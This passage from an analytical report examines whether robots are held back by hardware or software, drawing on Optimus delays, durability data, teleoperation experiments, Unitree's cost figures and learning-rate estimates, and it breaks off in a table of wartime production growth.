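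Musk's remark about a month is informative because he has usually been too optimistic about Optimus and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults to investors, but it is not a measurement of how long the robot lasts. If a robot works 20 hours a day, a month is about 600 hours.

Tesla's quarterly report sounded more positive. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla said it had made its first humanoids to production standard and that its existing processes could make a commercial product. But Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or sales, and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank. Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

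Hands are only part of the delay. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and in earlier remarks reported by UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, Musk said that production would go only as fast as "the unluckiest, slowest, dumbest part". A new electric car can use existing suppliers for wheels, mirrors and windshields, but Musk said in a call transcribed by AllMind that Optimus has no such supply chain, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. 尝鲜派 reports Musk's estimate that manufacturing the robot at scale is at least ten times harder than designing it.

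In early December, Musk put large-scale production of Optimus around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Meikuio's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026) notes that he did not say how many robots that would mean.

Tesla's case is good evidence that problems with hands can delay a well-funded company for more than a year. It is weaker evidence about robots in general, because Tesla chose an unusually complicated hand and aimed for human-level dexterity. A company that used simple grippers would avoid most of these problems, though its robot could do fewer jobs. Better hands alone would not have made Optimus ready to sell, because the AI was also a problem. Futurism reports that the robots could take days to learn basic tasks, even after Tesla had collected hundreds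 of thousands of hours of training data.

### How long robots last

A robot's service life is how long it works before someone has to replace it. Mean time between failures, which is easy to confuse with service life, is the total working time of a group of robots divided by the number of failures. If 1,000 robots each work for 100 hours and ten break down, the mean time between failures is 10,000 hours, even though no robot has run for more than 100. Makers can therefore advertise a high figure for a robot that nobody has run for long.

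Factory arms have a long record on both service life and time between failures. The International Federation of Robotics assumes a service life of 12 years when it counts the robots in use worldwide, or almost 88,000 hours at 20 hours a day. Manufacturers often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures.

Humanoids have nothing comparable yet. The most detailed public account comes from Figure, which published results in November 2025 from about 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure, because Figure had squeezed the wrist joints, electronics and moving cables into a small space. The company simplified the wrist's wiring in Figure 03. It gave no failure rate, and 1,250 hours is only about two months of work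 at 20 hours a day. Those hours also don't show how long the robots could last, since Figure retired them in favour of the newer model.

Electrek reports that Boston Dynamics is shipping Atlas to Hyundai's factories, Agility's Digit works at Schaeffler, and UBTECH sells its Walker S2 to industry. These companies promote running times, payloads and quick battery changes, but none of these measures how often a robot breaks. To decide how many spare robots to order, a buyer needs a failure rate measured over thousands of hours of ordinary work.

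The only figure for how long a hand lasts comes from a much weaker source, an anonymous person in Tesla's supply chain quoted by the Chinese outlet LatePost in late 2025 and summarised by Particle News. That person said hands used by robots training to sort parcels lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each. Six weeks is 240 hours of use at eight hours each weekday, or 840 hours at 20 hours every day. At one grasp every ten seconds, that is about 86,000 to 300,000 grasps. The report predates Tesla's third-generation hand, so newer hands may last longer.

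### Why factory arms last longer

Factory arms last so long partly because they are used gently. The life of a gear's bearings is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a gear that runs at half its rated torque lasts about eight times as long. Strain wave gears are typically rated for 7,000 to 10,000 hours, so an arm working at half the rated torque can run for more than 50,000 hours on the same gears. Factory arms also move smoothly, while a humanoid's knees absorb a shock at every step and its hands bump into things.

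If the failure of any joint stops the robot, the robot's average time between breakdowns is one joint's average time between failures divided by the number of joints. The table is based on the assumption that each actuator fails once every 50,000 hours on average and that nothing else breaks.

| Machine | Actuators | Average time between breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | 6 | 8,300 hours |
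| Humanoid with simple grippers | 30 | 1,700 hours |
| Humanoid with 50 actuators | 50 | 1,000 hours |

A humanoid with 50 actuators would break down about eight times as often as a factory arm, even if its parts were equally reliable. To match the arm, each actuator would have to last about eight times as long. This slightly overstates the problem, because a robot with a broken little finger could often keep working until the end of its shift.

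A robot that broke down every 1,000 hours would still be useful. If each repair took four hours, the robot would be available more than 99% of the time, apart from charging. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need about 20 repairs a day, which a modest team of technicians could handle. Even if the robots broke down every week, as in Lee's example, four-hour repairs would take up only about 3% of each robot's time at 20 hours a day.

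Spare parts are a more serious problem. A robot whose two hands each last six weeks needs about 17 new hands a year, which would cost more than $100,000 at LatePost's price. Replacements also use up production capacity. A factory that makes two million hands a year could equip a million new robots, but it could keep only about 115,000 robots working if each hand lasted six weeks, or a million if each lasted a year.

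## What could today's robots do if the thinking were already solved?

Teleoperation gives a rough answer, because the person steering the robot supplies the thinking. If a skilled operator can do a task at a useful speed, the hardware is good enough for it. If the operator fails, or takes ten times as long as by hand, better AI may not be enough to make the same robot useful, though the problem may also be the link between operator and robot.

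Operators lose a lot by working through that link. Images and commands take time to travel, so the operator always reacts to a slightly outdated view. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) attributes part of the extra time that remote scanning took to this delay, since someone holding the probe can stop as soon as a blood vessel appears on the screen. Most systems also give the operator little or no sense of touch. The robot's fingers differ in length and often in number from the operator's, so every movement needs some mental translation.

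An AI running on the robot's own computer would avoid most of these problems. It could read the joint and touch sensors directly and practise for thousands of hours, while some volunteers in the experiments below had 20 minutes. Teleoperation therefore tends to understate what the hardware can do. But it overstates the hardware's endurance, because a trial lasts seconds or minutes, too short for a joint to overheat, the battery to run flat or a finger tendon to snap.

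### The same task by hand and by robot

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed ten everyday tasks, with 40 attempts at each. People using their own hands succeeded 397 times out of 400. Operators controlling a pair of robot arms succeeded in 77% to 90% of attempts, depending on the controls, and took 4 to 17 times as long. Folding a small towel took 22 seconds by hand and three to four minutes through the robot.

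Zhou and colleagues then added software, trained on earlier successes and failures, that made the controls push back gently when a movement seemed likely to fail. With the same arms and grippers, the success rate rose to 98.5%, but the tasks still took about 4 to 9 times as long as by hand.

In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, from surgeons to novices, to guide an instrument to five targets inside a model eye, by hand and then through a robot that held the same instrument. Everyone reached every target both ways without injuring the model eye, but they took three times as long with the robot. Some of the slowdown was deliberate, because the system shrinks hand movements threefold for precision and caps the robot's speed. The volunteers were still getting faster after four rounds of practice.

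*DEXOP* (Fang, Romero and colleagues, 2025), from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, includes the hardest tasks. Four people did four jobs both with their bare hands and by controlling a robot arm with a motorised three-fingered hand. The robot gave them no sense of touch.

| Task | Time through the robot, compared with bare hands | Success through the robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound scan | 1.2 times | image almost as well centred | *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* |
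| Reaching targets in a model eye | 3 times | no failures | Hoxha and colleagues |
| Opening a bottle | 4 times | not stated | Fang and colleagues |
| Ten everyday tasks, with software help | 4 to 9 times | 98.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Ten everyday tasks, without help | 4 to 17 times | 77% to 90% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Fitting a light bulb and lampshade | about 21 times | 15 of 20 | Fang and colleagues |
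| Closing a cardboard box | about 21 times | 3 of 20 | Fang and colleagues |
| Driving a tiny screw with a power drill | never finished | 0 of 20 | Fang and colleagues |

The robot loses the least performance when it already holds the tool and only has to move it, and the most when its fingers have to grasp something, feel whether the grip is right and adjust.

### How much of the slowness comes from the body?

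Fang and colleagues also tested a third way of working, which helps distinguish the limits of the robot hand from those of the controls. The volunteers wore the group's glove-like device, which links their fingers to an unpowered copy of the robot hand and lets them feel what it touches. They drove six screws a minute with it, compared with eleven by bare hand and none by teleoperation. The light bulb took 11 seconds, compared with 4 by bare hand and 86 by teleoperation.

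Across the four tasks, the three-fingered hand was only two to three times slower than a human one. Its motorised version can press about as hard at the fingertips, at roughly 55 newtons, and its knuckles turn as fast, although its middle joints turn only a third as fast. Weak motors therefore can't explain why none of the remote operators could work the drill. Fang and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't tell whether the index finger was on the trigger. The worn hand relied on its wearer's arm and muscles, so the result shows that the shape of the hand is good enough, but not that the whole robot is.

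Koh, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *DEX-Mouse* with a motorised hand. Eight people used the hand either strapped to their forearm or mounted on a separate robot arm, with three kinds of controller. They succeeded 76% of the time with the hand on their forearm, taking 11 seconds on average, compared with 46% and 19 seconds on the robot arm. The gap was widest for pushing a nail into a fitted hole, which worked 55% of the time on the forearm and 11% on the robot arm. In *DexEXO* (2026), 14 students also did worst when controlling a robot hand remotely, although they rated that method the most comfortable.

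Koh and colleagues then trained an AI on 200 recordings of each task, made with the hand mounted on a person's forearm, and let it control the hand on a robot arm.

| Task | Person steering the remote arm | AI controlling a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a ball and placing it | 80% | 90% |
| Putting a nail in a hole | 18% | 50% |
| Hammering | 60% | 95% |

The AI beat the people at all three tasks. The comparison is loose because the AI used a different model of arm, made only 20 attempts at each task and handled objects that moved by a few centimetres at most. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the hardware can't do a task just because a remote operator failed at it.

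Speed can improve in the same way. Most robots learn manual tasks by copying teleoperated demonstrations, including the hesitation. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on how fast people move when they hold a gripper by hand, then used it to retime slow robot recordings without changing the path. A robot arm trained on the new timing stacked cups in 3.5 seconds, down from 6.0, and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) took the timing from videos of people doing the task. The robot finished 36.5% sooner, and its success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points across two tasks. One was straightening a rope, where speed helps because a quick swing pulls the rope straight.

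The robot's body does limit its speed. Moon and colleagues note that working at a human pace can require more speed, acceleration or torque than the arm has, which makes it lag or trigger a safety stop. They wrote control software that slows the arm only where it would otherwise exceed those limits. When they used it with an AI trained on the original slow recordings, success at folding a towel rose from 13% to 97%. The arm had usually failed before because the software commanded movements it couldn't make.

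Based on these experiments, I think the robot's body alone slows it down by a factor closer to two or three than to ten, at least for short jobs at a table.

### Where robots already work on their own

In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how well robots do 14 tasks without human control. For each task, they took the best machine of any shape and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether the skill carried over to new places and objects.

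| Rating, February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking mixed items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |
| Pilot use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
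| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

The ratings mostly follow how predictable the surroundings are. A 10-centimetre error is fine when a robot is crossing a room but not when it is reaching for a glass. Warehouse picking involves difficult objects, from books to bags of sweets, but a company can arrange the whole building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows such items, works at close to human speed.

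Laundry shows the same pattern within one task. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which also took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. A pair of jeans is not much heavier than a few towels, so strength and battery life explain little of the difference.

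Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck, which makes software and training data the main limit today. In some of their cases, though, the robot's body is also a limit. A cleaning robot from Loki Robotics can carry a rubbish bag out of a building but can't tie it, because it has one arm. Vulcan can hardly move from its spot. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours.

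They treat speed as a lesser problem because robots, though typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day. That argument is too generous for factories and warehouses. Twenty hours is two and a half eight-hour shifts, which only makes up for a robot being 2.5 times slower. Figure's parcel-sorting humanoid was about four times slower than a worker in an hour-long demonstration, so it would do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day. A robot ten times slower would do two hours' worth. The argument is much stronger at home, since few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon while they are out.

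*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. That is a fair warning about buying one now, but it is less useful for this question because the failure rate doesn't show whether the hands or the software failed.

### The case for software and the case for hardware

People who think software is the limit argue from teleoperation. A reader replying to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* wrote that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours. A superintelligent AI should do at least as well, the reader argued, so for such an AI "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". A commenter in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* expects billions of robots within a few years if a cheap AI could steer a robot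 as well as a person can.

Recent progress with simple hardware supports part of this. Benjie Holson, who set the humanoid "Olympics", told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key without force sensors. However, Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's Olympic tasks at about 52%, which is poor by factory standards.

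The weak point is the step from thinking well to controlling a robot well. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, language models handled objects much better when they supervised a separate model, trained to turn camera images into arm movements, than when they controlled the arm directly. The pair usually did worse than the movement model alone, though the strongest language models helped on tasks it couldn't do by itself. General intelligence has not yet brought manual skill. The forecasting question assumes that it will, so these results are a reason to doubt that assumption more than a point in favour of hardware.

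Inference Magazine agrees that a lack of training data limits robots now, but argues that hardware will be the next limit. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand can hold 4 kilograms and NASA's Robonaut 2 can hold 9. The magazine argues that with ideal software, today's robots could do some economically useful tasks but nowhere near all human work.

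Both sides can be right, because they have different amounts of work in mind. The teleoperation studies support the claim that existing arms and grippers can do a good deal of useful handling, but not that existing hands could do everything, since no operator has yet driven that tiny screw with a remote drill. The forum commenter's billions of robots would also have to be durable and cheap enough to compete with people. Others in the same thread object that affordable robots are fragile and that people are still cheaper for many jobs. One reply is that better software would let cheaper hardware do the same job, since much of the cost goes on precise sensors and protected workspaces that make up for poor control.

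Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race* that mass production in China has outrun proven demand, which fits the view that robot bodies are not scarce today. Unready software could explain this, but Li says the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough, and reliability is partly a hardware problem.

### Machines that avoid the battery and the hand

Much physical work needs neither a walking robot nor a human-like hand, so if the thinking were solved, AI could start with machines that already exist in large numbers.

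| Machine | Power | Handling | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | mains cable | gripper or tool chosen for the job | the work has to come to it |
| Wheeled warehouse robot | battery, often 10 to 20 hours | lifts or tows loads | needs flat floors |
| Self-driving car or truck | large battery or fuel tank | none | someone has to load it |
| Drone | battery, about 2 hours at best | carries or drops small loads | weight and flying time |
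| Excavator or mining truck run by AI | usually diesel | bucket or dump body | does one kind of work |

Fixed arms are the largest group of robots in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2018. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

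Better AI could let these arms handle parts that arrive out of position, or switch between products without an engineer reprogramming them. This would help small manufacturers most, because they can't justify a custom production line. Rivière and Denain also give the opposing view that manufacturers have already split the work between narrow machines and human judgment, so better dexterity would add little.

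There are too few arms to replace much human labour, however good their software becomes. If all 5 million worked 20 hours a day at human speed, they would do the work of about 12.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. That is well under 1% of the world's workforce, and most of the arms are already in use.

Amazon has the best-known large fleet of mobile robots, with over a million robotic units in its buildings. Most have little autonomy and bring goods to people, who pick out the items. One model, Proteus, moves loads of up to 400 kilograms at walking pace. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

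Mining is the clearest case of AI taking over an existing kind of heavy machine. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks, which haul material around remote mines with very little human oversight. Batteries don't limit these trucks because they run on diesel, which delivers over 20 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a good battery pack, even after the engine wastes more than half. The same approach could work for excavators, tractors and cranes. Their operators sit in a cab and use levers, so the AI needs cameras and a connection to the controls instead of hands.

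Drones don't need fingers to inspect a boiler or deliver a parcel, but staying in the air takes so much power that battery life limits them more than it limits robots on wheels. Battery life also limits underwater robots, and a typical inspection model runs for about two hours.

Four of the 14 tasks on Epoch AI's list need a machine that both moves around and handles things: cleaning a kitchen, tidying a bedroom, watering plants and taking out the rubbish. Three others are pure movement, and the remaining seven, including laundry, parcels and cable work, could be brought to a fixed pair of arms. Rivière and Denain chose the tasks partly for their economic importance and not as a sample of jobs, so 4 in 14 is not an estimate of the share of human work that needs such a machine. Repair, care and much of construction also need both movement and handling, because the pipe, the patient or the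 building can't come to the robot. Some of this work may not need human-like hands, as Physical Intelligence has shown robots doing parts of the tidying and kitchen cleaning with simple grippers.

Employers could also divide the work among specialized machines. One commenter in the forum thread argues that a robot janitor is hard to build only because people treat "janitor" as one job. Separate machines could mop floors, stack chairs, change light bulbs and unclog toilets. Each would be simpler than a humanoid, but some would sit idle most of the time, such as a toilet robot in a building with one blocked toilet a month.

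## What does an hour of robot work cost, and how fast is that falling?

A specialised machine that sits idle most of the day is expensive for the same reason as a humanoid that breaks after a month: its owner has to recover the price over too few working hours. To compare a robot with a worker, a buyer needs to know what it costs to get an hour's worth of human work done:

cost per hour of human work = (price ÷ service life in hours + repairs + energy + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person

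Repairs, energy and supervision are costs per hour that the robot runs. Speed is 1 if the robot works as fast as a person and 0.5 if it takes twice as long.

A $30,000 robot that works 16 hours a day for three years runs for 17,520 hours, so its purchase price comes to about $1.70 an hour. If it wears out after a month of continuous use, the failure Musk said Tesla had to rule out for Optimus, the price comes to about $42 an hour.

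The other costs depend on the job, so the figures here are only illustrative. A robot that draws 700 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour. One $500 breakdown every 1,000 hours adds 50 cents. A technician who earns $30 an hour and looks after 20 robots adds $1.50. The robot that lasts three years then costs $3.81 for each hour it runs, or $7.62 to do what a person does in an hour if it works half as fast. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

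| Change to the example | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $7.62 |
| Price halves to $15,000 | $5.91 |
| Price doubles to $60,000 | $11.05 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $3.81 |
| Robot works at a quarter of human speed | $15.25 |
| Robot lasts one year instead of three | $14.47 |
| Robot lasts one month of continuous use | $87.53 |
| Every robot has its own supervisor | $64.62 |

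Doubling a robot's speed cuts the cost of each task by half, compared with 22% for halving its price. Speed matters more because it spreads every hourly cost, including the supervisor's wage, over more tasks.

Halving the price has the same effect in the formula as doubling the service life, but durability matters more in practice because it varies more. The 12 years that the International Federation of Robotics assumes for factory robots is about 120 times as long as a month of continuous use. Humanoid prices vary about 30-fold, from $4,300 for Unitree's cheapest to over $130,000 for some foreign models, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Buyers also know the price before signing, but can only guess how long the robot will last.

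Forethought puts the pay of American labourers at $13 to $26 an hour. At half of human speed, the example robot would have to last about 2,800 hours to match the cost of a worker paid $26 an hour, and 6,800 hours to match one paid $13. Figure's robots at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours before the company retired them. Payroll taxes and other employment costs raise the cost of a worker above the wage, which makes the robot more competitive, but wages are much lower in China, where most humanoids are made.

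A robot can also become obsolete before it wears out. If a household replaced its robot after three years and used it four hours a day, the purchase price would come to $6.85 an hour instead of $1.70.

### What humanoids have sold for

The best evidence on prices comes from Unitree, the Chinese company that shipped the most humanoids in 2025. It had to publish audited accounts to list its shares in Shanghai. The next table uses figures from its May 2026 prospectus, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026).

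| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average cost to make | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $87,300 | $10,800 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | $38,300 | $11,800 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | $24,500 | $9,000 | 63% |

Unitree's average price fell by 72% in two years, but its average cost of making a robot fell by only 16%. This reduced its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs but before research, marketing and other overheads. Unitree says the first year is not comparable because it sold only five early robots, when hardly any other company had one to sell.

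From 2024 to 2025, the average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 36% and their average production cost by 23%. In dollars, lower production costs account for about a fifth of the price drop, and the rest reduced Unitree's profit per robot. The 23% overstates how much cheaper any one model became to make, because sales shifted from the full-sized H1 to the smaller, cheaper G1. Unitree also credits better production methods and lower purchasing costs, and says that growing competition led it to cut prices.

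Prices could keep falling for a while without any engineering progress, because Unitree could cut its average price by more than half and still cover production costs. The company warns that prices may come under pressure as renting robots becomes less fashionable. It also reports that one of its costs rose in early 2026, when memory chips became much more expensive worldwide.

### Cheap robots and working robots

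Starting prices have fallen even faster than averages. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, the H1 sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023, while the G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,500) and the R1 Air at 29,900 yuan. But these are different machines. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and can hold roughly 2 kilograms in each arm, while Agility's Digit 5 can carry 23 kilograms.

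Most of Unitree's humanoids go to universities and research institutes, which want hardware for testing software. Others are used for teaching, entertainment or television performances. These buyers can accept a robot that works for an hour at a time and needs frequent attention. In its prospectus, Unitree says nobody has yet proved the battery life and durability of general-purpose robots on a large scale, and lists the durability of dexterous hands among technologies that are not yet mature.

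An R1 Air that lasted 1,000 hours would cost $4.30 an hour before repairs, which looks low next to a factory worker's wage. The comparison holds only for jobs the robot can do, which excludes moving boxes it can't lift.

Unitree's robot dogs already inspect substations, coal mines and chemical plants for some of China's largest companies. The models that do this work cost far more than the cheapest one, which sells for less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The average dog Unitree sold in 2025 cost three times that, and because the average includes many consumer models, the industrial ones must cost even more.

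### Where the money goes

Humanoid makers rarely publish the cost of each part, but component prices allow a rough budget. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The next table assumes 28 actuators in the body at $545 each, the price of the actuators in the open-source AGILOped, and two hands at $6,000 each, the price LatePost reported for Tesla's. The battery stores 2 kilowatt-hours and costs as much per kilowatt-hour as a pack for a bus or commercial vehicle. The amounts for the computer, sensors and frame are guesses.

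| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 28 actuators | $15,260 | 45% |
| Two dexterous hands | $12,000 | 36% |
| Computer, cameras and other sensors | $4,000 | 12% |
| Frame, wiring and covers | $2,000 | 6% |
| Battery | $414 | 1% |
| Total | $33,674 | 100% |

If the reducer is a quarter to a half of an actuator's cost, reducers account for 11% to 23% of the total. AGILOped's actuators are too weak for the hips of a full-sized humanoid, so leg joints for a robot that size would cost more, though a large buyer would get a discount.

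The hands are an even larger part of the running cost. If they last the six weeks LatePost gives, or 840 hours at 20 hours a day, a pair adds about $14 to every hour the robot runs. That is almost four times all the other costs in the earlier example combined, and it would raise the cost of having the robot do an hour of human work from $7.62 to $36. A simple gripper that costs a few hundred dollars avoids most of this expense, which is a strong reason to use one wherever the job allows.

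Unitree spends far less than this budget. Materials make up 82% of its production costs across all products, labour 8% and overheads 10%. If the same split applies to its humanoids, Unitree spends about $7,400 on materials for the average one. Even if all of that went on joints, a robot with 25 joints would have less than $300 for each, little more than half of what AGILOped's designers paid for a finished actuator.

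Part of the explanation is that Unitree's humanoids are small and the basic G1 has no dexterous hands. Unitree also designs and assembles its own motors, reducers and joint units, so it doesn't pay another company's profit margin on them. Its managers told investors in August 2026 that making core parts in-house was the key to controlling costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演*). It uses some of the same parts in its robot dogs, of which it sold more than 33,000 between 2023 and 2025.

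Mechanical parts, such as machined and die-cast pieces, made up 48% of Unitree's spending on materials in the first nine months of 2025. Electronic components made up 25%, and electrical parts, including batteries, made up 22%. These figures cover all of Unitree's products, but they match the budget above in that most of the money goes on moving and supporting the body, and little on powering it.

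### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Other industries show a similar pattern, known as Wright's law:

unit cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the total number of units made so far. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. It equals 1 − 2^(−b), so an exponent b of 0.23 gives a learning rate of 15% and one of 0.42 gives 25%.

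Judging by Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025 and the rapid growth in production, manufacturers had probably built between 50,000 and 100,000 humanoids by late 2026. Going from 50,000 to 10 million takes about 7.6 doublings. At a 15% learning rate, unit cost would fall to 0.85^7.6, or about 29%, of its starting value, so a robot that cost $30,000 to make would cost about $8,700. At a 25% learning rate, unit cost would fall to about 11% of its starting value, and the same robot would cost about $3,300.

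Nobody knows the right learning rate for humanoids. Forethought collected estimates from other fields of how many times production must double to halve the cost. The two right-hand columns below convert them into learning rates and apply them to the same $30,000 robot.

| Field | Doublings to halve the cost | Learning rate | Robot's cost after growth from 50,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% | $150 to $17,700 |
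| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% | $150 to $3,600 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% | $2,100 to $17,700 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% | $2,100 to $10,400 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7–29% | $2,100 to $17,700 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | $5,100 |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | under a cent |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | $150 |

Forethought warns that it has no trustworthy data for robots, and that the investment firm ARK published its estimate without the underlying numbers. The rows for farming, the whole economy and Moore's law are also a rougher guide than the others, because they come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that measured the effects of research effort rather than the number of units produced.

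ARK's 50% is hard to believe over so many doublings. It would bring the robot down to $150, less than the $234 its battery would cost at today's average price per kilowatt-hour. ARK has also long held Tesla shares, so it benefits if investors expect cheap robots.

### A check against Unitree's costs

Unitree's accounts imply a learning rate of roughly 7%, meaning that average production cost fell by about 7% with each doubling of cumulative sales. In 2025 its cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 to 5,632, which is 3.8 doublings, and its average production cost fell by 23%.

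But Unitree had already learned a lot from its robot dogs, which use similar joints. Combined sales of dogs and humanoids since 2023 rose from about 10,700 to 38,900, which is only 1.9 doublings, so the same fall in cost works out to 13% per doubling. For the dogs alone, the average production cost fell by 39% between 2023 and 2025, or about 14% per doubling.

These figures cover one company for two years, and changes in the mix of models affect all of them. They fit the 15% case better than the 25% case and are far below ARK's 50%. The difference between 7% and 13% also shows that a learning rate means little without specifying which products count towards the total.

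The same problem affects any forecast for humanoids, because they contain many parts that other industries already buy in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories make 7 billion cameras a year, so ten million robots would add little to camera makers' experience. If half of the $30,000 goes on such parts and their cost stays the same, while the other half falls by 25% with each doubling, the robot would cost about $16,700 at 10 million units, not $3,300.

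Few companies have tried to make the expensive parts, such as dexterous hands and humanoid joints, cheaply in large numbers. There may be a lot left to improve, so costs could fall faster as production grows. Rapid cost declines can also last, as they did for batteries. Ziegler and Trancik found that lithium-ion cells became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the market's cumulative size between 1992 and 2016.

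### How past forecasts turned out

People who stand to profit from robots make many of the forecasts about them, and banks can have a stake too. CITIC Securities, which sponsored Unitree's share listing, owned about 4.5% of the company through its affiliates. The accounts in Unitree's prospectus are more reliable than a forecast because an auditor checked them and Unitree is legally responsible for errors.

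Musk's forecast of about 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 was far too high. BloombergNEF, which had less at stake, was also wrong when it expected battery packs to get cheaper in 2026. Costs can also turn out lower than estimated. In May 2025 Forethought put the cost of producing a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, but Unitree made its small humanoids that year for an average of about $9,000. An estimate for one kind of humanoid can be wrong by a factor of ten for another.

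### From cheaper robots to cheaper work

The cost of robot work falls by a smaller percentage than the robot's price, because someone still has to repair, charge and supervise the robot. In the earlier example, a $30,000 robot does an hour's worth of human work for $7.62, and $4.20 of that is repair, charging and supervision. At a 15% learning rate, manufacturers would have to multiply their cumulative output by 200 to cut the robot's price to 29% of $30,000. The same work would then cost $5.19, about a third less.

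Better software could save a similar amount even if no more robots were built. If the robots needed little enough help for one technician to look after 100 instead of 20, an hour of robot work would cost $5.22. If they also worked as fast as a person, it would cost $2.61.

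## How quickly could robot production grow?

In the earlier cost example, a 200-fold increase in humanoid production made robot work about a third cheaper. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI how fast such an increase could happen. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, that buyers will pay for as many as factories can make, and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion.

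Their starting point is what factories built in 2025.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Continuing the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million robots, but Denain and Rivière call this speculative. Numbers are easy to double while they are growing from a few hundred to a few thousand, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because companies buy those to inspect and guard sites.

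### Growth after past demand shocks

The estimate of how much faster production could grow if demand suddenly jumped is based on wars. The table shows the yearly growth factor in output before and after each shock, so 2.8 means that factories built 2.8 times as many units as the year before. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
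| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

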